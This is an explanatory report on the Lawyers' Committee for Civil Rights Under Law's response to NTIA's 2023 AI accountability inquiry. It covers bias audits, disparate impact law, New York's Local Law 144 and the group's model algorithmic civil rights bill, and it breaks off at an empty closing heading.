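# The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's comment on NTIA's 2023 AI accountability inquiry

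## What did NTIA ask in 2023, and why did a civil rights group answer?

On 13 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a request for comment (RFC), a call for written views from the public, on how to hold AI systems and the organisations behind them to account. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit that has fought discrimination in the courts since the 1960s, responded. It wanted enforceable checks on discrimination by AI systems and pressed for legislation it had drafted. NTIA published its conclusions in a March 2024 report.

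### NTIA's role

Zhu (2022), in *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, an overview for Congress, lists the agency's four main jobs: managing the radio spectrum that federal bodies use, administering broadband grants, researching telecommunications, and advising the President on telecommunications and information policy. The AI inquiry was part of its advisory role. Zhu contrasts NTIA with the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator that Congress directly authorized to make communications rules. NTIA is part of a cabinet department, the Department of Commerce, and gets its policy functions from the President through the Secretary of Commerce.

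That remit does not allow NTIA to write binding rules for AI companies or to penalise one whose product discriminates, but NTIA can recommend that Congress or another agency do so. A commenter who wants either therefore has to persuade NTIA, which then has to persuade someone with the power to act.

NTIA took a broad view of its advisory role. Alan Davidson, then head of the agency, announced the inquiry at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April, two days before its formal publication. Hendrix (2023), in *NTIA Launches “AI Accountability Request for Comment”*, reports that Davidson listed bias in hiring and financial systems among the agency's concerns, and quotes a remark that NTIA thinks about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it says now. This gave the Lawyers' Committee an opening to promote a bill.

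### The request and its 34 questions

NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2023) contains 34 numbered questions, many with several parts. The public had until 12 June 2023 to reply. NTIA asked about what it called AI assurance, meaning reliable evidence for outsiders that a system is legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The main tools it discussed were audits, assessments and certifications. NTIA used "AI" broadly to include automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, so a score that a landlord uses to screen tenants could fall within the inquiry even if the formula behind it was simple.

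In question 3, NTIA listed eight goals that people had proposed for accountability measures. The first was that a system should not substantially contribute to harmful discrimination. NTIA asked what tradeoffs exist among the goals and whether a single team could test for all of them. One tradeoff is between testing for discrimination and protecting privacy. To compare a system's results by race, an auditor has to know or estimate the race of the people it scored, and collecting that information reduces people's privacy.

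In question 4, NTIA asked about collective harms, including harms to the health and safety of marginalised communities. Question 16 was about when in an AI system's life to examine it. NTIA used bias as its example there, quoting a federal standards publication that traces bias to choices about data, models and placement, and to the decision to use AI at all. Question 22 was about missing data, and NTIA gave the example of an employer who may have no past results against which to judge a newly built hiring tool.

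A second group of questions concerned the role of law. NTIA asked whether accountability practices could have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds (question 1e), and which existing laws requiring audits or assessments were most and least useful (14). It asked how a system's risk should determine the scope of accountability measures, voluntary or mandatory (17), and whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier to accountability (26). NTIA went furthest in question 30, where it asked whether regulation should mandate accountability measures, what a federal AI law should contain, and which agency should enforce it.

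None of this committed NTIA to a mandate. NTIA also invited evidence that accountability mechanisms hold back innovation and American competitiveness (7), and asked what audits cost and who should pay for them (28). But local governments had already adopted or proposed compulsory checks. The notice cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and a District of Columbia bill that would have required companies to share audits of certain algorithms with the district's attorney general.

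### Audits and impact assessments

NTIA used the words "audit" and "assessment" throughout the notice but conceded that neither has a standard definition. Writers often use "assessment" for an organisation's review of its own system, and "audit" for an outsider's review against accepted benchmarks at one point in time. In practice, insiders and outsiders both conduct audits and assessments.

In an audit, someone examines an AI system against stated criteria. The audit is independent if that person works for neither the developer, who builds the system, nor the deployer, who uses it on people. An impact assessment is a study, usually written by the developer or deployer, of the harm a system may do or has done.

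An employer that buys software to screen job applications might write an impact assessment recording which applicants the software could harm, what data the vendor trained it on, how the employer will limit the harm, and whether it needs the software at all. An auditor might only compute pass rates by race and compare them with a fixed threshold. The assessment covers more, but the employer is judging its own purchase. The auditor may have no stake in the result, but can still approve software that does real damage if the threshold is poorly chosen. NTIA noted the worry that narrowly scoped reviews create a "false sense" of assurance.

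The Federal Register notice describes independent audits that differ in how much access the auditor has. They range from "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, to "white box" audits, in which the company opens its models and processes to the auditor. Civil rights groups have long experience with black-box audits. For decades, fair-housing organisations have sent testers of different races to the same landlord and compared the answers.

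### Who replied

On 16 June 2023, four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 written comments. NTIA's subsequent report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), gives the figure as over 1,440 unique comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and a few from elected and other government officials.

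NTIA classified about 48% of the institutional comments as coming from industry, including trade associations, 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups, and 15% from academic and other research organisations. Out of 175 comments, those shares are about 84, 65 and 26. The percentages exclude individuals, who outnumbered institutions by about seven to one, so industry's share of all comments was much smaller. An NTIA employee read every comment, and because NTIA was not counting votes, a single detailed filing could in principle matter more than a hundred short ones.

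### The Lawyers’ Committee

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law dates from 21 June 1963, when President Kennedy met 244 lawyers at the White House and urged them to help move the civil rights struggle from the streets to the courts. Two days earlier he had introduced the bill that became the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to its own *History*, the committee at first considered itself temporary. Its early volunteers in Jackson, Mississippi, served two-week terms and mostly handled criminal cases. Over the next decades its lawyers turned to large lawsuits over voting, schools, housing and employment.

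Some of that work concerned the hiring tests that came before automated hiring. The group won a suit over the federal civil service entrance exam in which the government had to show that the exam was related to the job. It later challenged employment tests used by the Nassau County Police Department and the City of Buffalo. In a case against the New Jersey State Police, a consent decree allowed 2,000 rejected Black and Hispanic applicants to reapply. Software that scores applicants is also a selection test, so a lawyer can ask the employer whether its scores are related to the job.

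David Brody launched the Digital Justice Initiative, the technology programme of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in 2019, according to the group's *David Brody*. The initiative's priorities include "digital redlining". Redlining originally meant refusing loans or services to people in Black neighbourhoods. On the initiative's page, the group applies the term to algorithms that recreate or amplify old inequalities because they were not carefully designed and tested, for example by keeping housing advertisements from Black Americans or job openings from women.

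The group had taken that argument to court before NTIA's inquiry. In December 2021 it joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other organisations in a brief supporting a 55-year-old prospective tenant. According to ACLU's *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company, et al*, the tenant alleged that nine landlords routinely and intentionally excluded older people from the audience of their Facebook housing advertisements. The group also filed a brief in a related suit against Facebook over advertisements for financial services. Facebook's defence, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Confronts Facebook’s Attempts to Dismiss Digital Redlining Lawsuit*, was that its algorithm treated everyone equally and that any fault lay with the advertisers. Such a dispute, in which a system's builder and its user blame each other, is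 close to what NTIA had in mind in question 15, on where accountability should fall along the chain from developer to customer.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had also sought new laws and regulation. Its *Privacy Legislation and Regulation* lists a 2019 model privacy bill, written with the advocacy group Free Press, and July 2021 comments in which the organisation and its allies told financial regulators that banks must carefully design, test and monitor their AI models. In July 2022 the group endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill that combined privacy rules with civil rights protections. The bill, which NTIA's notice cites, would have required large data holders to assess the risks of certain algorithms and report on how they reduced them. That Congress ended in January 2023 without passing it. The Lawyers' Committee had been arguing for years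 that the lack of a federal law was a barrier when NTIA asked about it three months later.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Two legal theories underlie most of what the group said about algorithms. One, disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, and a claimant has to prove intent. For example, in a Miami housing case, the group obtained a court order to seize evidence of a decade-old racial coding system used to deny apartments to Black and Hispanic people. The case settled for $3.4 million.

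Disparate impact requires no such intent. It occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted the theory for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, through a statute the Lawyers’ Committee had helped develop. Under Title VII, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

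This second theory suits AI systems because a developer can leave race out of the data and still build a system with racially unequal results. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a separate civil rights coalition, gives the example of a lending algorithm trained on past loan decisions. Such an algorithm could reproduce historical redlining even if no one at the lender intended it. A claimant might find no evidence of intent but could still show the gap by comparing approval rates.

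In employment, reviewers usually start by judging the size of a gap between groups with the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the result is below 0.8, enforcement agencies following the guidelines generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants:

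- The selection rate for white applicants is 60/100 = 0.60.
- The selection rate for Black applicants is 36/100 = 0.36.
- The ratio is 0.36/0.60 = 0.6, which is below 0.8.

To reach the threshold, the tool would have had to pass 48 Black applicants, twelve more than it did. Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap, because one this wide would turn up only about once in a thousand such samples if the tool's underlying pass rate were the same for both groups. So the employer has a disparity that needs explaining.

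The ratio alone does not establish that the employer broke the law. It cannot prove disparate treatment because it contains no information about intent. It does not settle a disparate impact claim either, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires, and the claimant may be able to point to a fairer alternative. It also does not identify which feature of the tool or the applicant pool produced the gap.

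The ratio can also be misleading. If a tool passes 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is again 0.6, but one more successful Black applicant would raise it to 0.8, and the difference could easily be due to luck. With larger numbers, the ratio can hide a large disparity. A tool that passes 97 of 100 white applicants and 80 of 100 Black applicants has a ratio of about 0.82, which clears the threshold, though it rejects Black applicants nearly seven times as often. Software that only checks for 0.8 will miss both problems, even though the guidelines allow for them.

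NTIA knew of these difficulties. In a footnote, it cited an audit by Christo Wilson and colleagues of a vendor's claim that its hiring tool satisfied the four-fifths rule, along with expert testimony on how hard such audits are to do well. The calculation also counts only people who applied. If an advertising system never showed the vacancy to most of the qualified Black workers in a city, those workers would not be among the 100, and the ratio could still be a perfect 1.0.

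## What did the Lawyers' Committee ask NTIA to support?

Each position described here comes from a dated document that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote, joined or endorsed, because no copy of its comment to NTIA was available. Those documents are fairly consistent. The group wants privacy legislation to include anti-discrimination protections, algorithmic impact assessments and strong enforcement, and it made versions of that request from 2019 onwards. It may have told NTIA something more specific.

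### The Leadership Conference's separate comment

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also answered NTIA, and its comment is easy to mistake for the Lawyers' Committee's. The Leadership Conference (2023) dated its comment 12 June 2023, the last day of the comment period, and its letterhead lists Damon Hewitt, the president of the Lawyers' Committee, as a board member. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, wrote on behalf of itself and its Media/Telecommunications Task Force. Hewitt's board seat shows that the two groups are close, but it does not make the coalition's comment a statement of the Lawyers' Committee's position.

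*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA issued after the inquiry, cites a "Leadership Conference Comment" on the need to involve people other than AI developers and deployers in writing standards. Anyone tracing either group's influence should note that this citation refers to the Leadership Conference coalition, not the Lawyers' Committee.

### Which systems, and when to test them

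The Lawyers' Committee has commented on more than one industry. Its July 2021 comments to financial regulators addressed lending models. In November 2021 it urged the California Privacy Protection Agency, then a new regulator, to prohibit discriminatory uses of consumer data, limit the data that companies may collect and keep, and conduct robust oversight. A ban on discriminatory uses of data would apply to much more than AI, since a company could violate it with a mailing list sorted by postcode.

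Two documents from after the comment period also cover advertising and policing. In written answers following a Senate hearing on 13 December 2023, Hewitt (2023) described a digital advertising system that "fuels both intentional and unintentional discrimination" against Black people and other people of colour. The senators had asked about a bill to stop large advertising companies from owning more than one part of that system, and Hewitt replied that the Lawyers' Committee had taken no position on it. A joint comment to the National Institute of Justice, dated 28 May 2024, said that police use of AI causes significant civil rights harms. The privacy group EPIC (2024) posted that comment under a file name that includes the Lawyers' Committee's initials.

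The clearest guide to timing is the 2021 request that banks monitor their models as well as test them, which implies checks both before and after release. Testing before release can miss discrimination that appears later and that only monitoring would catch. For example, a lender might test a model on past applicants and find similar approval rates by race, then start advertising in a new city where the same model rejects far more Black applicants.

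### Who would check, and who would enforce

The bills the group endorsed before 2023 give more detail. David Brody testified to the House consumer protection subcommittee on 14 June 2022, and the group lists his testimony among its statements on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Three weeks earlier, the Lawyers' Committee and 58 other organisations had written to congressional leaders asking for a privacy law that protected civil rights online. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed the bill on 19 July.

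A House committee approved the bill the next day. That version had two separate duties for algorithms:

- A company that developed an algorithm for consequential decisions had to evaluate its design and inputs, including the training data, before deploying it.
- A large data holder had to assess every year any algorithm it used that posed a consequential risk of harm. Broadly, this meant a company with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than five million people.

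The harms to look for included disparate impact by race, sex, religion, national origin and disability, and unfair barriers to housing, jobs, credit, education, insurance and healthcare. Companies had to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, within 30 days, and could choose to publish a summary.

The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced the bill. It also had a private right of action, which would eventually have let people sue if an algorithm unlawfully discriminated against them. They could not have sued a company just for skipping its assessment, so only public officials could have enforced that requirement.

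The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act of 2019, an earlier bill that the group endorsed, also required companies to assess their own algorithms each year for discriminatory results and let them choose whether to bring in an outside auditor. Its enforcement was tougher, allowing people to sue and recover between $100 and $1,000 per violation per day, or their actual losses if those were greater.

The record before NTIA's inquiry therefore shows firm support for compulsory assessment and weaker support for compulsory independent audits. But an endorsement shows only what a group will accept, because advocates regularly back bills that give them less than they would have written themselves. The Lawyers' Committee had by then written its own bill.

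### The case against relying on existing law

Civil rights law already prohibits much of the conduct that worries the Lawyers' Committee. On 25 April 2023, twelve days after NTIA published its questions, four federal agencies said in a joint statement that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems. Kristen Clarke, who signed for the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had previously led the Lawyers' Committee. In 2018, she and Brody wrote an article titled "It's time for an online Civil Rights Act".

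Those two positions are compatible because a statute can apply to an algorithm and still not cover some of the companies involved, or be too hard for a victim to use.

The first issue is whom the laws cover. Federal employment law regulates employers, employment agencies and unions, and a software vendor may be none of these. The federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but leaves out most shops, and courts have disagreed about how far such laws apply to businesses that exist only online. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said in its own comment to NTIA, which Goodman quotes, that companies that build and deploy AI are not always recognised as the kind of entity these laws cover, and can use the ambiguity to argue that the laws do not apply. Facebook made a similar argument when it tried to blame its advertisers.

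Discrimination by automated systems is also hard to prove. A tenant who meets a landlord and is rejected may suspect it, but someone who never sees an advertisement has no reason to, and someone rejected by a scoring tool may not know the tool exists. Senator Dick Durbin told NTIA that a company might also use automation to get around laws that require proof of intent. Even a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require that proof, needs selection rates, which the company usually holds.

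The Justice Department's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, is a good counterexample to the claim that existing law is too weak. The department sued under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and in January 2023 it announced an agreement on how Meta would change the system that decides who sees housing advertisements. But it took the federal government to get this result, and the settlement covered only one company. I would not expect a single applicant with an ordinary lawyer to achieve the same.

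### The case against voluntary checks

When an audit is voluntary, the company chooses the criteria, the auditor and whether anyone sees the result. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, told NTIA that certifications generally show only that a product followed promised guidelines, typically written by the developer or its industry. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that accountability measures have to affect what developers care about most, and that voluntary ones do not. Goodman cites both comments and the term "audit-washing", which means using weak audit criteria to misrepresent how well a system performs or how risky it is.

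These arguments support making audits compulsory. The Lawyers' Committee also demanded strong enforcement. A legal duty that nobody checks may change very little, and there has since been some evidence on this from New York City.

### Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023, about three weeks after NTIA's deadline, so commenters could not have known how the law would work in practice. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates that they use such a tool. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can lawfully keep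 using a tool that does badly in the audit, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, with fines of up to $500 for the first and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 ($500 + 364 × $1,500).

Whether a $546,500 fine deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an audit costs $40,000. An employer that cares only about money will skip it if the chance of a full fine is below 40,000/546,500, or about 7%, because the expected fine is then less than the cost of the audit. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is roughly $27,000. In this simple model, doubling the fines would deter employers as much as doubling the rate of detection. Real employers also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, so some will comply anyway.

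Few employers seem to have posted the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't cover it. That is easy to do because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement, and an employer can say that its recruiters make the final decision. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from violations, a problem the researchers called "null compliance".

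Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are generally fair, because an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law does not cover it.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, has more power to investigate than a student searching the web. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

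RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city agency had found one. The two public bodies applied the same law and reached very different results. The count doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because the violations were potential and one company could account for several.

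The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The law has a serious design flaw, because an employer that ignores it entirely is harder to catch than one that posts a defective audit. Job applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them, according to the same newsletter, so the agency cannot count on complaints to identify these employers.

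New York's experience fits the Lawyers' Committee's view that assessments need strong enforcement, but it does not prove it. No similar city with the same law and vigorous inspectors is available for comparison, and the narrow definition of a covered tool may explain as much of the low posting rate as weak enforcement does.

A right to sue would do little without reliable notice, because an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to call a lawyer. The 2022 federal bill would have required companies to file assessments with the FTC, which would have helped somewhat by giving officials a list of those that had complied. Officials would still have had to find the companies that had decided the law did not apply to them.

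## What would the group's model legislation require?

The Lawyers' Committee has published two model bills, complete texts that lawmakers can adopt or borrow from. It released the Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act with Free Press Action on 11 March 2019, according to Free Press (2019). It published the Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023, six months after NTIA's comment period closed, so the group could not have pointed NTIA to the published version. It is unclear whether the comment referred to the 2019 bill or an early draft of the later one.

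### What changed between 2019 and 2023

The 2019 privacy bill included civil rights protections. When the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law launched it, the group said the bill would ban discrimination in economic opportunities and online public accommodations, require audits for discriminatory data processing, and give people the right to see and control their own data.

The group's 2023 model bill would regulate algorithms directly. It divides duties between developers and deployers and adds a requirement that systems be safe and effective. It would leave federal enforcement to the FTC alone, whereas the group's earlier bill also gave enforcement powers to the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2019).

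The drafters took much of the 2023 text from other bills. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's summary of key provisions, *Online Civil Rights Act*, they adapted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and borrowed from several other proposals, including the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act. Senator Ed Markey introduced that bill in 2021, and Common Dreams (2021) quoted David Brody calling it a "strong roadmap for digital justice".

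### Which systems and decisions it covers

A tenant-screening tool shows how the duties fit together. Suppose a software company sells landlords a score from 0 to 100 that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent. The company trained its model on credit histories, incomes and eviction filings. A landlord with 4,000 apartments rejects anyone who scores below 60.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023) applies to "covered algorithms", which must meet two conditions. First, the algorithm must use machine learning, other AI techniques or something of similar complexity, or be a fixed formula derived from such a process. Second, it must play a part in a "consequential action", which is an act likely to affect people's access to housing, jobs, education, credit, insurance, healthcare, public benefits or other listed goods, or the terms on which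 they get them. The list also includes elections, policing and the courts, and the FTC could add to it.

The screening tool passes both tests. It would still pass if the landlord's staff made the final decision, because the definition includes algorithms that only help a human decide. The New York employers' argument that recruiters make the final decision would therefore fail under the bill. But a landlord who adds up points on a simple home-made scorecard would probably fall outside the bill, which is narrower in this respect than NTIA's inquiry.

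The bill also covers businesses that serve the public without a physical location, which settles whether public accommodations law reaches online companies.

### The ban on discrimination

Neither the developer nor the landlord may offer or use the tool in a way that discriminates or causes a disparate impact. The protected characteristics include race, religion, sex, disability and source of income. Source of income matters a great deal to renters who pay with housing vouchers, because the federal Fair Housing Act does not list it. Age is not included, which is odd because the group had supported a 55-year-old tenant's case over housing advertisements.

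Suppose 500 white and 500 Black people apply to the landlord in a year. The tool passes 350 white applicants (70%) and 245 Black applicants (49%), so the Black pass rate is 0.7 times the white pass rate. The landlord would have to show that the score is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as collecting rent.

Even then, the applicants could win by proving that an alternative would serve that interest with a smaller gap. Suppose an expert retrains the model without the eviction cases that landlords lost or dropped. The new version predicts missed rent just as well and passes 345 white applicants (69%) and 300 Black applicants (60%), a ratio of 0.87. The original score would then be unlawful.

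This resembles Title VII but requires less of the claimant. She doesn't have to show that the company refused to adopt the alternative. She also doesn't normally have to identify which part of the algorithm caused the gap, because courts would presume that the algorithm works as a single whole unless the company proved otherwise. An outsider who can't see the model would have trouble proving a case without that presumption.

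### Testing before and after release

The developer and the landlord each have to examine the tool, in this order:

1. Before selling the tool, the developer asks whether its use could plausibly harm anyone. If so, it hires an independent auditor to study the design, the training data, the test results and any search for less discriminatory alternatives.
2. Before using the tool, the landlord asks the same question about its own plans. If harm is plausible, a second audit covers the data the landlord will enter, the process the tool replaces and whether the tool is proportionate to the need.
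3. Every year, the landlord asks whether the tool plausibly caused harm in the previous twelve months. If so, an auditor reports on what the tool did, including any racial gap and its likely cause.
4. The landlord sends the developer a summary within 30 days. The developer reviews its customers' assessments once a year and decides whether to change the tool.

Both companies must send their full evaluations, assessments and reviews to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them. They must also publish summaries, but may remove trade secrets from them.

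The developer's yearly review could catch problems that no single landlord would notice. A landlord with 40 Black applicants a year can't easily distinguish a biased tool from chance, but a developer with 200 such customers has results for 8,000 people. How well this works would depend on what the summaries contain, which the bill leaves to the FTC.

"Harm" means any adverse effect that is more than trivial. Losing an apartment qualifies, so an honest developer of a tenant-screening tool could hardly avoid a full audit. But a dishonest developer could record a finding of "no plausible impact" and keep it on file for five years without the FTC seeing it, because developers have to send the agency only full evaluations. New York's inspectors also had trouble with findings they couldn't see.

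### Who may be the auditor

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot have an employment relationship with a company that sells or uses it, or a significant financial interest in one.

The bill lets the company being audited choose its auditor, and the company presumably also pays for the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The bill's definition of an auditor also sets no professional qualifications. However, the FTC would have the full reports, so its staff could check any that looked suspicious. The bill lets the agency hire up to 500 more people for this and related work, and creates a career track for algorithm auditors in the federal government.

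### Duties of the developer and the landlord

Both companies would owe a duty of care, meaning that they could offer or use only tools that are "safe and effective". Effective roughly means that the tool performs as reasonably expected and as advertised. The safety test is much more demanding. Among other things, a company must reasonably conclude that:

- the tool is unlikely to cause people substantial harm;
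- the benefits to the people it affects probably outweigh the costs to those same people;
- those people can reasonably avoid it.

The third condition would be a serious problem for tenant screening. If most large landlords in a city bought the same tool, renters there could not reasonably avoid it, so the bill, read literally, would make the tool unlawful because so many landlords used it. The second condition is also strict, since the landlord's own savings seem not to count unless renters share them.

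The developer could license the tool only under a written contract with instructions for its proper use, and the contract could not relieve either company of liability. The developer also could not knowingly sell the tool for a use its evaluation had not covered, such as screening job applicants.

The bill also limits the collection of personal data, and developers would generally need a person's express consent to train an algorithm on their data. Publicly available information is exempt. Eviction filings, one of the most contentious inputs to tenant scores, are usually public court records, so the data rules probably wouldn't cover them, but the ban on discrimination would.

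### What the applicant would learn

A renter would get a notice of no more than 500 words when she first encountered the tool. If the landlord rejected her, she could ask for a free explanation of why the algorithm gave her that result, including at least the three most important factors. If one of those was an eviction filing against someone else with the same name, she would know what to dispute.

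The bill would give people the right to appeal an algorithm's decision to a human or opt out of the algorithm altogether. The value of both rights would depend on the FTC, which the bill orders to write rules within two years on when people may use them.

### Enforcement

The FTC, state authorities and individuals could enforce the bill. In a suit by a state attorney general, a court could impose a penalty of $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue over three years, whichever is greater. If the landlord's revenue averaged $80 million, 4% would be $3.2 million. The landlord could then expect to save money by skipping a $40,000 audit only if its chance of paying that penalty were below 1.25%, compared with about 7% for a full year of fines in New York.

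Individuals could sue for three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and ask for punitive damages and lawyers' fees. If 55 of the rejected applicants each won the minimum for one violation, the landlord would owe $825,000. Before suing, applicants would have to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. A clause in the rental application forcing disputes into private arbitration would be unenforceable.

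This private right of action is much stronger than the one in the 2022 privacy bill, because people could sue over any violation, including a missing audit. If the violation did them no concrete harm, they might have to sue in state court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people cannot sue for damages in federal court without such harm.

The bill's section on the FTC seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to exceptions in three paragraphs that do not exist, and otherwise gives the agency only its usual jurisdiction, which excludes banks. The FTC therefore could not use the bill against a bank's lending model, although states and borrowers could.

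### The AI Civil Rights Act in Congress

According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Damon Hewitt said at the launch that legislators could adopt the bill "in whole, or at least in part". The NAACP, the National Urban League and other civil rights organisations endorsed the bill. After a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published an AI report in May 2024, the Lawyers' Committee criticised the report's proposals and urged Congress to use the committee's model bill as a blueprint.

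Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act that September. He and Representative Yvette Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025. The House text, as reproduced in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, follows the model closely. It has the same division between developers and deployers, the same two-stage evaluations and the same $15,000 and 4% figures. The main differences are these:

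| | Model bill (2023) | AI Civil Rights Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers an audit | Any adverse effect that is more than trivial | An adverse effect based on a protected characteristic, involving force or coercion, or infringing a constitutional right |
| Finding of no harm | Company keeps a record | Company also sends it to the FTC |
| Age discrimination | Not listed | Prohibited |
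| Explanation of a decision | A right, in listed cases | FTC studies whether a right is feasible |
| Separate limits on collecting personal data | Yes | No |
| FTC enforcement against banks | No | Yes |

Some of the changes are clear improvements. Officials would have a list of the companies that had claimed their tools were harmless, which the model bill did not provide for. Companies would also have to publish a warning that an audit does not guarantee that a tool is safe or legal, a sensible response to audit-washing. The sponsors removed the condition that people be able to avoid the tool, so a popular screening product could be lawful.

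The 2025 version weakens the annual check. The model bill requires a landlord to hire an auditor if harm over the past year is plausible, while the 2025 version requires this only if the landlord's own preliminary review identifies a harm. A landlord that reviews its results carelessly, or never compares them by race, could therefore avoid the audit that would have found the problem. The 2025 version also removes the rejected renter's right to an explanation, at least until Congress acts on the FTC's study.

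The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says on its *AI Civil Rights Act* campaign page that it champions the bill. Clarke's 21 original co-sponsors were all Democrats, and the House had a Republican majority. In February 2026, AGORA listed the bill as proposed but not enacted. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Cost, lawsuits and overlap

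Business groups generally prefer voluntary rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told NTIA that AI governance should be flexible and rest on a "voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder process". The Chamber wrote this before the Lawyers' Committee published its 2023 bill, but the two still disagree about whether the rules should be voluntary.

The cost of audits is a good objection, mainly because of small deployers. The model bill applies some duties only to large businesses, such as a yearly certification by an executive, but it doesn't exempt small businesses from audits. A $40,000 yearly audit costs our landlord $10 per apartment, but it would cost a landlord with 20 apartments $2,000 per apartment. The smaller landlord would probably stop using the tool and go back to personal judgement, which may be just as biased and is harder to test.

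Hewitt told senators that assessments would foster innovation by building expertise and establishing good practice. The group also argues on its campaign page that civil rights laws made housing and job markets fairer without destroying them. That is true, but those laws did not require a yearly independent audit of each landlord. A better answer would be to let small landlords rely on the developer's audit unless they use the tool in an unusual way. The model bill requires developers to share information with their customers, but it does not let small landlords rely on the developer's audit.

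The fear of excessive litigation also has some basis. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of biometric data, and in 2023 its supreme court ruled that the restaurant chain White Castle could be liable for every scan of an employee's fingerprint. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law the next year to limit each person to one recovery. The model bill has a similar risk because it sets damages per violation without defining how to count violations. Courts could award less, since damages are discretionary, but a company deciding whether to settle can't rely on that. Congress could cap damages for paperwork errors and keep the full amount for discrimination.

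Critics can also point out that much of this is already illegal. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to name the company that supplied it. Massachusetts renters who used housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a screening company, and in 2024 won a settlement of about $2.3 million and changes to its scoring.

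The SafeRent case shows that existing law can apply to a developer, but the case came after the damage was done and set no binding precedent because it settled. Federal enforcement also depends on who is president. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. A new statute enforced only by the FTC would have the same weakness, which is a strong reason to let states and individuals sue too.

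### Federal override of state AI laws

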